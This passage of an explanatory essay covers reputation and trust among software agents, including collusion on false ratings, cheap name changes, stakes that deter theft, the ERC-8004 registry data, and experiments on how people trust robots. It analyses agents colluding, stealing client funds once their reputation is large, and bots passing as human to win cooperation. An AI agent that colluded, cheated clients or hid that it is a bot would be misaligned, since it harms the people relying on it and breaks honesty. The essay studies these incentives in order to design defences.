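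The last row shows how collusion defeats both kinds of weighting. The agent and a partner report a large deal between themselves, and the money goes back to whoever paid it. This works especially well when ratings are weighted by value, because one false report can outweigh the real betrayal ten times over. With equal weights the pair would need many more false reports, but a program can produce them quickly. An agent with five good ratings and five bad ones would go from 50% to over 90% with 50 false good ones. False bad ratings could ruin an honest competitor's reputation just as quickly.

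### Whose ratings count?

A system can resist false ratings by giving less weight to raters it has no reason to believe. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, a client discounts a rater's reports according to her own experience of that rater's advice. Ten good ratings count as four if she has found the rater's advice good eight times and never bad, and as zero if she has no experience of the rater.

Designers of teams of language-model agents have adopted similar ideas. In *DRF* (2025), agents score one another's solutions but not their own, and scores from agents with high reputations carry more weight. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) has each agent discount second-hand reports so that they can't overwhelm what it has seen for itself. This limits the damage from false reports, but it helps least when two agents have never met, because they have only reports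 to go on.

A rater's own reputation usually depends on what others say about it, so the calculation seems circular. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, solves this by repeating the calculation until the scores settle. Each agent counts its good dealings with each other agent, subtracts the bad ones, treats negative results as zero, and scales the results to add up to 1.

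Suppose agent A gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C. B gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to C, and C divides its trust equally between A and B. An agent's new trust value is the sum of the shares that others give it, each multiplied by the giver's current trust value. For A, this means

new value of A = 0.8 × value of B + 0.5 × value of C.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
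| 1 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.173 |
| Final | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 |

C ends with the lowest value, so its opinions count least. (The final list of values is an eigenvector, hence the name.) Because the values always add up to 1, they rank agents against each other rather than estimate how likely each one is to keep faith. If all three agents were cheats, one of them would still come first.

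Now suppose C gives all its trust to a confederate, D, and D gives all its trust to C. Trust flows from A and B to C, but none returns, so after enough steps C and D hold all of it. EigenTrust limits this by returning part of the trust at every step to agents chosen in advance as trustworthy. If A and B are the chosen agents and receive a fifth of the total each time, C and D end up with 44% between them. Without D, C would have had 14%.

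The pair would have gained nothing if A and B had not trusted C at first. Colluders therefore need some real customers, as the sellers of the fake painting did. EigenTrust also assumes that an agent that deals honestly will rate honestly, but an agent could sell both good files and false ratings.

### A public registry of agents

Software agents now have a large public reputation system based on ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. One registry gives agents identities, another collects ratings from their clients, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of their work. The first two went live on Ethereum in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all the registries' activity on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May. They found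 over 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings. No one had yet deployed the registry of independent checks on these blockchains.

Researchers conclude that agent ratings in a blockchain registry can't serve as a signal of trust. Clients choose what their numbers measure, so one may be rating how often an agent is online and another how often it succeeds. A single rating can move an agent's overall score. Few ratings come with evidence that any deal took place. The median cost of building or destroying a reputation is about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other blockchains. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using another account.

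Many people appear to have taken advantage of the low cost of false ratings. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as taking part in coordinated rating. Removing these accounts' ratings left 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents, respectively, with none. *AgentValve* calls these only "candidate coordinated campaigns" because the analysis links accounts that received their first money from the same source, which some honest users could also share. False ratings are cheap however many of these accounts were innocent.

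ERC-8004 makes proof of payment optional for ratings. Requiring it would rule out ratings for deals that never happened, but colluders could still pay each other. If the marketplace took a 2% fee, the false deal worth 10,000 in the earlier table would cost them 200, while the betrayal it covered up brought in 1,000. The fee would have to exceed 10% to make the cover-up unprofitable, and honest traders would have to pay it too.

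Someone could instead check the work. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes reputations for agents that write and review software, based on evidence from the particular kind of task. An agent that fixes small faults well wouldn't automatically gain a reputation for security audits. The problems it leaves open include how to measure the strength of a check, how newcomers get started, and how to keep up with agents that adapt to the system.

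Penalties can deter false ratings even when checks catch only some of them. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes that agents caught colluding on false reports should forfeit a stake, lose reputation and be excluded from future work. If collusion gains an agent 1,000 and checks catch one false report in five, a stake of more than 5,000 deters collusion without any other penalty. A smaller stake can work if an excluded agent also loses a lot of future business and can't return under another name.

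## What if an agent can drop its name and start again?

The threat of exclusion from a market deters cheating only if the cheat can't come back. A trader who cheats a village has to move away, which is a real loss. A software agent can return to the same market a minute later under a new name with no ratings, and clients can't tell it from an honest beginner.

Suppose agents can change names freely and clients trust anyone with no betrayals on record. With the payoffs from the first section, an agent could cheat a new client every week, changing its name each time. It would get 15 a week, while an honest agent gets 10. Being more patient wouldn't give the agent a reason to be honest, because cheating gets it more every week.

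### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem among people on the early internet. They found that much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established reputations. An agent that drops its name then has to accept that treatment again, so the old name is worth keeping.

The necessary dues depend on the temptation. Cheating gains the agent T − R this week, but next week it starts as a newcomer. It keeps faith if

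δ × (value of an established name − value of a new name) ≥ T − R.

At a δ of 0.8, an established name is worth 50 to an honest agent. If betrayal pays 15, a new name must be worth at least 6.25 (5/0.8) less than the established one to remove the gain from betrayal. One week of unpaid trial work is enough, since it costs the newcomer 10. If betrayal pays 40, the gap must be at least 37.5, which takes seven unpaid weeks.

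Honest newcomers have to work those seven weeks too, though they have cheated nobody. This is the social cost in the paper's title. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium in their model, including any that treats strangers well, sustains significantly more cooperation than the one with dues.

A marketplace could instead charge 37.5 for a name. The fee deters cheating just as well as the unpaid weeks do, and the marketplace can spend the money on something useful. But the fee shuts out an honest agent that expects to do only three jobs, because it would earn only 30 from them. Friedman and Resnick also consider giving each participant a single free name that it can never replace. For software, the name would have to belong to the owner, who could otherwise get a new one by starting another program.

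### What sellers did on eBay

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the feedback histories of eBay sellers. A seller's weekly sales were typically growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage.

To find out whether buyers had become harsher or sellers more careless, Cabral and Hortacsu had a student compare the first and second negative comments each seller received, without knowing which came first. The student judged the second comment nastier in 51% of cases, about what chance would produce. Cabral and Hortacsu concluded that the sellers had changed, because a damaged reputation gave them less to protect. The test is indirect, since buyers might complain more readily without writing more harshly.

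Sellers with low reputations were more likely to leave. Sellers also received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. A seller who had decided to drop a name might well exploit it first. But a failing business might also ship late for a few weeks and then close, and its account would become inactive in the same way.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu note that sellers who leave may return under a new identity. They also describe sellers who built up good ratings as buyers before they began to sell. Their model suggests that better sellers gain more from doing this, presumably because they expect to keep the name for longer. But an agent that can buy from itself could easily build such a record and avoid the dues expected of newcomers.

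### Why a better name can be a bigger temptation

Even if sellers with damaged names have less to lose, the agents with the best names may not be the safest, as *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows. A good reputation attracts business, and an agent with more business has more of its clients' money to steal.

Their model describes a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is how good the agent's ratings are, and the maturity is how much recent evidence supports them. Together they determine how much business clients entrust to the agent in each round. A high level attracts more business when the record is mature, so a perfect score based on two ratings attracts little.

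In each round, the agent either stays honest or steals. An honest agent earns a fee, f, on every unit of business and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. An agent that steals takes a share, θ (theta), of the business it is handling, then pays to re-enter the market and starts again with a low level and low maturity. In the main numerical example, θ is 0.7 and f is 0.06, so a thief takes 70 cents of every dollar it handles, while an honest agent earns 6 cents.

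Gatta and colleagues define temptation as the total value of stealing minus the total value of staying honest. This is broader than T − R because it includes everything that happens after the present round. We can call it the lifetime gain from theft to distinguish it from T − R.

The gain is easiest to work out when reputations change very slowly. An honest agent with business v can then expect to keep about the same amount of business, so honesty is worth fv/(1 − δ). Theft is worth θv, minus the re-entry cost, plus whatever the agent will earn under its new name. Those last two amounts don't depend on v, so the lifetime gain is

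θv − fv/(1 − δ) + a constant.

It rises with the agent's business, and so with its reputation, when

**θ(1 − δ) > f.**

When δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.07, which exceeds the fee of 0.06, so a better reputation makes theft more attractive. When δ rises to 0.95, the left side falls to 0.035, below the fee, so a better reputation makes theft less attractive.

Suppose the best possible reputation brings in $1,000 of business a week, a new name brings in $10, and re-entering the market costs $50. These amounts keep the proportions of the paper's example. The table compares an agent with $200 of business a week to one with $1,000.

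| | Theft at $200 | Honesty at $200 | Theft at $1,000 | Honesty at $1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| δ = 0.9 | $95 | $120 | $655 | $600 |
| δ = 0.95 | $101 | $240 | $661 | $1,200 |
| δ = 0.9, with a 30% stake | $35 | $102 | $355 | $510 |

In the first row, the smaller agent stays honest and the larger one steals. Each dollar of weekly business is worth 70 cents to an agent that steals and 60 cents in fees to one that stays honest, so only the cost of starting again can keep an agent honest. That cost is about $45 after allowing for earnings under the new name. It outweighs the extra 10 cents per dollar from stealing until the agent has about $446 of business a week.

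In the paper's example, business is proportional to the square root of level times maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 would therefore start to steal once its maturity passed about 0.22. A client who followed the usual advice to prefer the agent with the longer record would be choosing the one about to steal from her.

At a δ of 0.95, a dollar of weekly business is worth $1.20 in fees, and both agents stay honest. This holds until δ falls to 0.914, which is also the threshold for repeated dealing, (T − R)/(T − P), with T at 0.7, R at 0.06 and P at 0.

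The slow case leaves out growth. An agent with $200 of business that expected to reach $1,000 would have another reason to stay honest, though perhaps only until it got there. A thief could also rebuild its business faster if reputations changed faster. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer and found that the slow-case formula was almost exact when new information had a weight of 0.1% in each round. As they raised the weight towards 20%, the formula became less accurate, and in parts of the range a better reputation no longer increased the gain from theft.

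They also compared an agent that has to start again after a theft with one that keeps its old name. Theft generally paid at more levels of reputation when the agent kept its name. Suppose an agent's level and maturity are both 0.9, and each new round counts for a tenth of the level. If its clients rate a theft at zero, its level drops to 0.81 but its maturity doesn't fall, so it loses only about 5% of its business. Such forgiving scores are a worse problem for a market than name changes, because a thief can keep most of its business without changing its name.

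Gatta and colleagues used no market data for these results. They chose the values of θ and f for illustration and left testing the model on real agent markets to later work. The clients in their model also respond to an agent's reputation without considering how much the agent could steal. A client who understood the first row of the table would give no agent more than $446 of business a week.

### What a stake adds

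A stake makes theft more expensive without requiring clients to distrust newcomers. An honest agent eventually gets its stake back, so it loses less than it would by paying an entry fee.

In the model, the stake is a fixed share of the business the agent handles. A stake of 30% cuts a thief's take from 70 cents on the dollar to 40. Honest agents also lose income, because they can't use the staked money elsewhere. If locking up a dollar costs 3 cents a round, their income falls from 6 cents per dollar of business to 5.1. At a δ of 0.9, the figure for theft is now 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04, which is less than the 0.051 for honesty. The lifetime gain from theft therefore falls as reputation grows, and both agents in the last row of the table stay honest.

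By the same arithmetic, a much smaller stake of 8% would have been enough to keep even the larger agent honest, because the prospect of losing future fees provides most of the deterrent. An agent on its last job has no future fees to lose, so it would need a stake of about 66%. A marketplace that doesn't know which agents are about to leave must either require the larger stake from everyone or accept some thefts.

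A larger stake can also weaken the incentive to stay honest. A $100 stake costs a thief $100 once, but it costs an honest agent $3 every round, which adds up to $30 at a δ of 0.9 and $150 at a δ of 0.98. When the cost of locking up a dollar exceeds 1 − δ, raising the stake makes theft relatively more attractive to agents with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show that in the slow case this never turns an honest agent into a thief, as long as the cost of the locked money stays below the fee. If it exceeded the fee, honest work would lose money and the stake could defeat its purpose. They suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

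A stake may also lower the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake can reduce the effort of an agent that never steals, and can't increase it. Good work earns the agent money by attracting business, but with the stake, each dollar of business earns 5.1 cents instead of 6. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

The same proof implies that an honest agent works harder when its ratings are lower, since it has more to gain by improving them. The eBay sellers instead seem to have worked less hard after their first bad rating, possibly because a single complaint can change what buyers believe about a seller's character, whereas in the model it only lowers an average.

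The model also assumes that a thief always loses its stake. As with false ratings, stakes have to be larger if some thefts go unproved. Someone has to decide whether the agent cheated, and that person may be mistaken or corrupt. Gatta and colleagues, citing Hu and Rong's 2025 comparison of trust mechanisms in agent protocols, say that reputation may need support from proof, stakes, validation or other constraints.

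### What the agent protocols record

Developers have started building these mechanisms for software agents. ERC-8004, the standard behind the public registries of agents, covers names and ratings. x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025, lets a program pay for data or computing within an ordinary web request. ERC-8183, a draft standard from February 2026, holds a client's payment until someone approves the work.

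| Protocol | What it records | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | The account that controls a name, a link to the agent's description, and ratings | Who is behind the account, which model is running, and whether a rated deal took place |
| x402 | A payment from one account to another | Whether the buyer received what it paid for |
| ERC-8183 | The budget, the deadline, a reference to the submitted work, and the verdict on it | Whether the verdict is right |

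Names under ERC-8004 are cheap enough to register in bulk. Xiong and colleagues found single transactions on Ethereum that registered up to 182 agents, and such batches account for 48% of the agents there. Most registrations are little more than names. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little sign of activity.

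In the first draft of the *ERC-8004* standard (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent authorised a client to rate it when it accepted the client's task. The version now in use has no such step, and Xiong and colleagues found that between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Because honest clients might not have attached this evidence, the researchers also checked the raters' accounts on Base. Only 6.2% had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 normally uses there.

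An agent that wants to start again under a new name needs a record that looks mature, and it can create one with false ratings for a few cents.

So far there has been little to steal. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in x402 payments that the researchers could trace to it, and the average was under $17. These sums are too small to show whether reputations on the registry would deter a serious theft.

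*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) protects the payment itself. The client puts the budget into escrow, so the agent can't take its fee and disappear. After the agent submits a reference to its work, an evaluator chosen when the client created the job either releases the payment or returns it to the client. The client can't withdraw the money at will once the work is submitted, but can get it back if nobody decides by the deadline.

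However, the client may also be the evaluator. It could then take the work, reject it, and keep the money, so the agent would have to trust the client. An honest, separate evaluator removes this danger, but a dishonest client could appoint a second account of its own. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, one participant proposes choosing evaluators at random and having them put up stakes, which would have to be larger than any bribe.

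Escrow may also cover only a small part of what an agent handles. In one of the draft's examples, a client hires an agent to exchange one digital currency for another. The agent receives the client's capital at the start and must deposit the new currency before it can submit the job. If it never makes the deposit, the client can reclaim the fee after the deadline, but nothing in the example returns the capital. On a $1,000 exchange with a $10 fee, the client would get back only the $10. Such an agent still needs a reputation or a stake to keep it honest.

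Crapis and colleagues recommend reporting the outcome of each job to the ERC-8004 registry. This would tie ratings to funded jobs, though colluders could still pay one another.

### Should a record survive a copy, an update or a sale?

A name can also stay the same while the agent behind it changes. Whether the record should carry over depends on what clients use it for. The record is evidence of how the agent will behave, and it is also valuable to the owner, who would lose that value through a betrayal. A change to the agent can weaken one of these reasons for trust without weakening the other.

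An owner might run ten copies of an agent, with the same model and instructions. The copies would probably act alike in the same situation, so one copy's conduct is good evidence about the others. But if they have separate records, a betrayal ends the business of only the copy that committed it. At a δ of 0.8, with each copy earning 10 a week, a copy will turn down any betrayal payoff up to 50. If all ten share a record, a single betrayal ends the business of all ten, and the limit rises to 410.

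A shared record gives less protection against an owner who is planning to leave. The owner can lose the record only once, so they would do best to have all ten copies cheat in the same week. The limit then returns to 50 for each copy.

Another drawback of separate records is that the owner can keep spare names. It can cheat under one established name and carry on under the next, having already met the demands placed on newcomers under both. Xiong and colleagues found one unidentified account on Ethereum that had received 2,500 agent names, and another on BNB Smart Chain that had received 3,200. Nothing shows that anyone intended these as spares, but a client could not rule it out.

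An update leaves the owner with just as much to lose, but it makes the old evidence less reliable. The client needed to be 91% sure that her agent was steadfast before giving it a large order, and seven clean rounds at a betrayal payoff of 60 made her 92% sure. Then the owner updates the model. Suppose the client thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the update didn't change the agent's character, and that otherwise the agent is as likely to be calculating as steadfast. Her confidence drops to 84%, but two more clean rounds at 60 bring it back to 91%, so she doesn't have to start from nothing.

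Bad records need stricter treatment because the owner decides when to update. If every new version began with a clean record, an owner whose agent had just cheated could erase the betrayal by announcing an update. A client should keep counting the betrayal until she has evidence that the update removed its cause.

She also has to know that an update has happened. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, an AI developer pointed out that the language model isn't part of the agent's signature, so an owner can replace it and keep the name. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, model or software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. A client could then look up the model's record with other operators and the operator's record with other models. An owner could still misreport the version. Secure hardware can prove which program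 it is running, but such proofs belong in the one ERC-8004 registry that nobody had yet deployed when Xiong and colleagues looked.

A sale changes the owner's incentives even if the software stays the same. Under ERC-8004, a name is a token that its owner can sell. The sale clears the address that receives the agent's payments, but the ratings are tied to the agent's number, so they pass to the buyer. In the earlier example, a name that brings in $1,000 of business a week is worth up to $700 to a buyer who plans to steal and vanish. An honest buyer would pay up to $600 if its δ is 0.9, or $1,200 if it is 0.95. If honest buyers are impatient, thieves will outbid them for the best names.

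One argument for still allowing owners to sell their names is that it gives an owner who is about to retire a reason to keep faith until the end. Such an owner has no future business to protect, but a clean name will sell for more than a disgraced one, provided that buyers hear about betrayals before they pay.

Clients can watch for sales, since blockchains make transfers public. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) lists changes of ownership alongside each agent's ratings. But many transfers are innocent. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 names on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate accounts, apparently to hand them out. A transfer matters more if the agent already has ratings, but a seller can avoid recording the transfer by giving the buyer the account's secret key. For a large order, a client would do better to rely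 on the record of a company she could sue.

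## Do people come to trust robots that keep faith?

An agent gains by keeping faith only if the people it deals with rely on it more after honest dealings and less after betrayals. Researchers have looked for this response by having people play money games with robots or computer programs.

A person in such a game may have to decide whether to rely on the machine, or whether to keep faith with a machine that has relied on them. Someone who expects a robot to be honest may be willing to rely on it but also see an easy chance to cheat it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a single choice covers both decisions, so a person may defect because they distrust the machine or because they want to take advantage of it.

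### Entrusting coins to a robot

In *Trust and Cooperation in Human-Robot Decision Making*, Wu, Paeng and colleagues (2016) used a game that separates the decision to trust from the decision to cooperate. Both players start each round with 10 coins and entrust between 1 and 10 of them to the other. Each then keeps or returns the coins it received, and returned coins double. If both entrust 5 coins and return what they receive, each ends the round with 15. If only one keeps the other's coins, that player ends with 20 and the other with 5. The number of coins a player entrusts measures trust, and the decision to return coins measures cooperation.

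The temptation to keep the coins in this game equals the number entrusted, since a player who keeps 5 coins ends up with 5 more than one who returns them. A player who entrusts a coin gains one if it is returned and loses one if it isn't, so entrusting is worthwhile when the chance of return is above one half.

Wu and colleagues recruited 230 people online and paid them $0.25, plus up to $0.50 depending on their winnings. Participants played 16 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Some believed their opponent was a human and the others that it was a robot, but all faced the same program. It entrusted 3 coins at first, more after rounds that went well, and only 1 after a round in which either player had kept the other's coins. It returned what it received unless the participant had kept the program's coins twice in a row. It was also programmed to keep the participant's coins in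 round 8 if it hadn't already kept any.

Both groups began by entrusting 5.0 coins on average. Just before the betrayal in round 8, people who thought they were playing a robot entrusted 7.2 coins, and people who thought they were playing a human entrusted 6.8. The gap grew after the betrayal. *Human-Robot Trust and Cooperation Through a Game Theoretic Framework* (Paeng, Wu and Boerkoel, 2016) is a shorter account of what appears to be the same experiment. It reports that people tended to regain trust in the "robot" but not in the "human". The two groups returned coins at nearly the same rate throughout.

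So people did come to trust a faithful partner more, and slightly more if they thought it was a robot. The second finding is fragile. The statistical test that Wu and colleagues report appears to measure whether the gap between the groups changed over the rounds, and it only just passes the usual 5% threshold. The partners also differed in how fast they answered. The "robot" answered at once, while the "human" answered after random delays meant to make it seem real, though the paper describes the partner's supposed nature as the only thing varied. People may take hesitation as a sign that a partner is considering betrayal. If so, they could have given the "robot" extra coins because it answered quickly, rather than because they thought it was a robot.

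Rivalry is another possible explanation. In the "human" group, 24% of people said their main aim was to beat their opponent, compared with 9% in the "robot" group. On the questionnaire, participants rated humans as more trustworthy than robots by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but the coin counts suggested the opposite.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 32 students. Half played beside a Nao, a small humanoid robot that spoke its moves aloud, and half played with a supposed human. Trust grew in both groups until round 8 and then fell, with no significant difference between them. After the betrayal, the robot group cooperated 8% less than the other group. With only 16 people in each group, one or two uncooperative players could produce a gap of that size.

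### Trusting a robot that copies people

In *Trust in Humans and Robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) ran one round of the investment game with 387 participants at Chapman University, mostly undergraduates. Each truster could send up to $10, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent.

Eighty-five trusters faced another participant, and 71 faced a "robot", a computer program. When the program received money, it looked up what human trustees had returned after receiving the same amount and picked one of those returns at random. Another 73 trusters faced the same program, but whatever it kept went to a participant who made no decisions. Schniter and colleagues explained all this to the trusters before they chose.

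| Trustee | Average sent | Truster's average final sum |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human | $6.01 | $10.14 |
| Robot | $6.11 | $9.79 |
| Robot with a human beneficiary | $6.18 | $10.40 |

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Trusting barely paid in any group, since a truster who sent nothing would have finished with $10.

These trusters knew that the robot offered the same odds as a human trustee, so anyone who cared only about money had no reason to treat the two differently. Schniter and colleagues had predicted equal investment partly for this reason. Their result counts against a strong general aversion to relying on machines, but it doesn't show that people trust robots as much as they trust each other, or how much they would trust a robot whose behaviour they had to predict for themselves.

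Trusters' feelings differed more across the three types of trustee than their investments did. Trusters felt more grateful the more a trustee returned, and this relationship was strongest when the trustee was human. The standardised coefficient was 0.70 for the human, 0.42 for the robot and 0.28 for the robot with a beneficiary, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Losing money to a human also made trusters angrier than losing the same amount to either robot.

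Schniter and colleagues suggest that these feelings would matter if the same partners met again. People might grow more attached to a reliable human than to a reliable robot, and might be quicker to leave an unreliable human than an unreliable robot. If so, a robot would gain less loyalty than a person by keeping faith, and would lose partners less quickly by cheating. The participants played only once, so this remains a conjecture.

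### What happens when a bot admits what it is

The programs in both experiments followed fixed rules and had no use for the money. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall and colleagues (2018) tested S#, an algorithm that learns from its own payoffs. They paired it with people in five repeated games and found that it could establish cooperative relationships with them.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) used a similar algorithm, S++, in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its initial target is the payoff from mutual cooperation. S++ keeps its current strategy as long as it meets its target, and tries other strategies when it falls short. In practice, it rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

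The experimenters recruited 698 people online, each of whom played at least 50 rounds with a human or the bot. About half the people in each group received false information about their partner, so 180 played a human they believed to be a bot and 160 played a bot they believed to be human.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with a human. Cooperation between humans declined over the game, while cooperation with the bot held steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not they were right. A bot that passed as human therefore got more cooperation than a real human did. A bot identified as a bot got less, and matched humans only late in the game, after cooperation between humans had declined.

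In an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people treated supposed bots and supposed humans about equally in the first round. By the second round they were cooperating less with supposed bots, whether the partner had cooperated or defected in the first, and the gap was still there after 50 rounds. The team concludes that people didn't get over their prejudice even after experiencing the bots' cooperation.

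The bot's learning may have helped preserve the gap. When people defected, S++ lowered the payoff it expected and became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. It lowered its expectations further when its partners knew it was a bot. A small prejudice in the second round could therefore have made the bot less cooperative, which would have given people a better reason to defect. Testing a bot with a fixed rule, such as tit-for-tat, would show whether the prejudice lasts when the machine doesn't lower its expectations in response.

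Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told another 190 participants, before they played, that they would be playing a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These participants cooperated no more than people who knew they were playing a bot but had received no advice.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think that the people affected would have to decide whether bots should be allowed to hide what they are if everyone earns more that way. These people would have to decide in advance, as a general policy, because a bot can't ask someone for permission to deceive them without giving itself away. The researchers compare such a policy to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen, but acknowledge that hiding a bot may conflict with respect and dignity in a way that hiding a musician doesn't. In Nature Middle East (2019), Mittelstadt, an outside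 commentator, hopes for a default "right to know", at least where an interaction could do material or psychological harm.

There is also a practical objection to bots that pass as human. They get cooperation by deceiving their partners, and a partner who finds out has good evidence that the bot, or its owner, is willing to deceive. The experiment measured what the deception gained over 50 rounds, but not what the bot would have lost afterwards if its partner had found out.

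### Trusting a machine and then cheating it

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found evidence that people cooperate less with a known bot because they don't mind cheating it, rather than because they expect it to cheat. People expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans, but took advantage of them more. The researchers ran nine experiments, according to *Ophelia Deroy*, a NOMIS Foundation news item about the paper's senior author.

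In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 participants from the earlier American experiments. Each person played one game, once, for real money. In the trust game, if the first player declined to trust, both players got 30 points. If the first trusted and the second kept faith, both got 70. If the first trusted and the second defected, the second got 100 and the first got nothing. By the formula from the first section, the first player should trust if the chance of good faith is above 30/70, or 43%.

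The experimenters told participants that the AI was being developed to care about the outcomes of its decisions much as humans do, and that it was aware of the points it could earn. In fact it chose at random, cooperating as often as people in the same position had. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Participant's decision | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
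|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trusts the partner | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Keeps faith with a partner that trusted them | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Distrust can't explain the second row, because the second player in the trust game knew that the partner had already cooperated and could no longer lose anything by what the partner did. Americans in that position kept faith with humans more than twice as often as with machines. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Americans who expected an AI partner to cooperate did so themselves 54% of the time, compared with 71% for those who expected a human partner to cooperate.

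These results suggest that some of the ten-point penalty for disclosed bots came from people exploiting them rather than distrusting them. They are harder to reconcile with the coin game, in which people returned a robot's coins as often as a human's. Repetition may explain the difference. Someone who kept the robot's coins twice in a row could expect it to retaliate, whereas people in the one-round games could cheat the AI without consequences. But this can't be the whole explanation, because S++ also punished prolonged defection, and people still cooperated less with it when they knew it was a machine.

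Guilt seems to partly explain the difference between countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants who had exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 0.7 in the United States and 2.5 in Japan. Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation of machines as absent in Japan, which is a little too strong. When they combined the two games, 61% of the relevant Japanese participants cooperated with AI and 69% with humans. That difference is not statistically significant, but their reported range of uncertainty includes cooperation with AI as low as about 48%. The evidence for a real difference between the countries is stronger, though it comes mostly from the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance.

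Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher who worked on both papers, warns in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it "will be cooperative no matter what". Her example is a self-driving car that nobody lets into traffic. A machine that yields to everyone faces this danger, but a steadfast agent can keep faith with those who rely on it and still stop cooperating with people who cheat it, as tit-for-tat would. This wouldn't help the self-driving car if it never meets the same driver again.

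How people treat a machine also depends on who they think receives its earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that they differed widely in what the machine earned and what researchers told participants about it. It then compared the main arrangements in an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants were much more generous and more willing to return favours when they knew a human would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew nobody would. When the experimenters told them nothing about the earnings, they showed little concern for the machine.

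This matters for purchasing agents, which usually act for a client. A seller who knows that cheating the agent means cheating a person might treat it better than the American participants treated the AI. But a human beneficiary did little for trust in the Chapman University experiment, raising the average investment by only 7 cents. That makes sense if people trust a machine based on what they expect to get back, but keep faith with it based on whom they would hurt.

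Both patterns have precedents. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* lists earlier findings that people lie and cheat more when they think they are dealing with a machine, and offer machines less when negotiating to form a team. But the data on disclosed bots date from the winter of 2017–18 and the Japanese data from 2021, before most people had talked with a language model. Familiarity with such models may since have changed the size or even the direction of these effects.

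### A robot that notices when someone relies on it

A robot can let someone down without any wish to cheat them, if it fails to notice that they are depending on it. Wagner (2012), in *Developing Robots that Recognize when they are being Trusted*, programmed a robot to detect such situations from a table of payoffs. An interaction requires trust if it meets four conditions:

1. The trustee doesn't act before the truster.
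2. If the truster trusts, the result for the truster depends on what the trustee does.
3. If the truster doesn't trust, the result doesn't depend on the trustee.
4. The truster prefers kept trust to no trust, and no trust to betrayal.

The trust game in the first section meets all four. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs fails the third, because a player who defects gets 15 or 0 depending on the other's choice.

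All four conditions concern the truster, so a robot that applies them can tell that someone is vulnerable to it, but not whether it would gain by taking advantage. The same table includes the trustee's payoffs, so a check for that gain would be simple to add. But adding it may be unwise, because a robot that doesn't compare those payoffs can't be swayed by them.

Wagner tried the test on a Nao robot, which played the investor in a version of the investment game. In each of ten rounds, the robot could invest up to four chips, each representing $5, and the chips it invested were then tripled. The experimenter played all ten partners in different costumes, five as doctors and five as firefighters. The robot learned to predict how partners in each type of costume would behave.

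The doctors always returned four chips. In the sixth round, the first firefighter returned every chip, taking the risk that the robot wouldn't respond by investing more. One version of the robot ignored this and kept maximising its own profit, and the next firefighter punished it by returning less. The other version recognised from this test that the person was trusting it and began to pursue the person's profit as well as its own. It invested more, and both sides did better.

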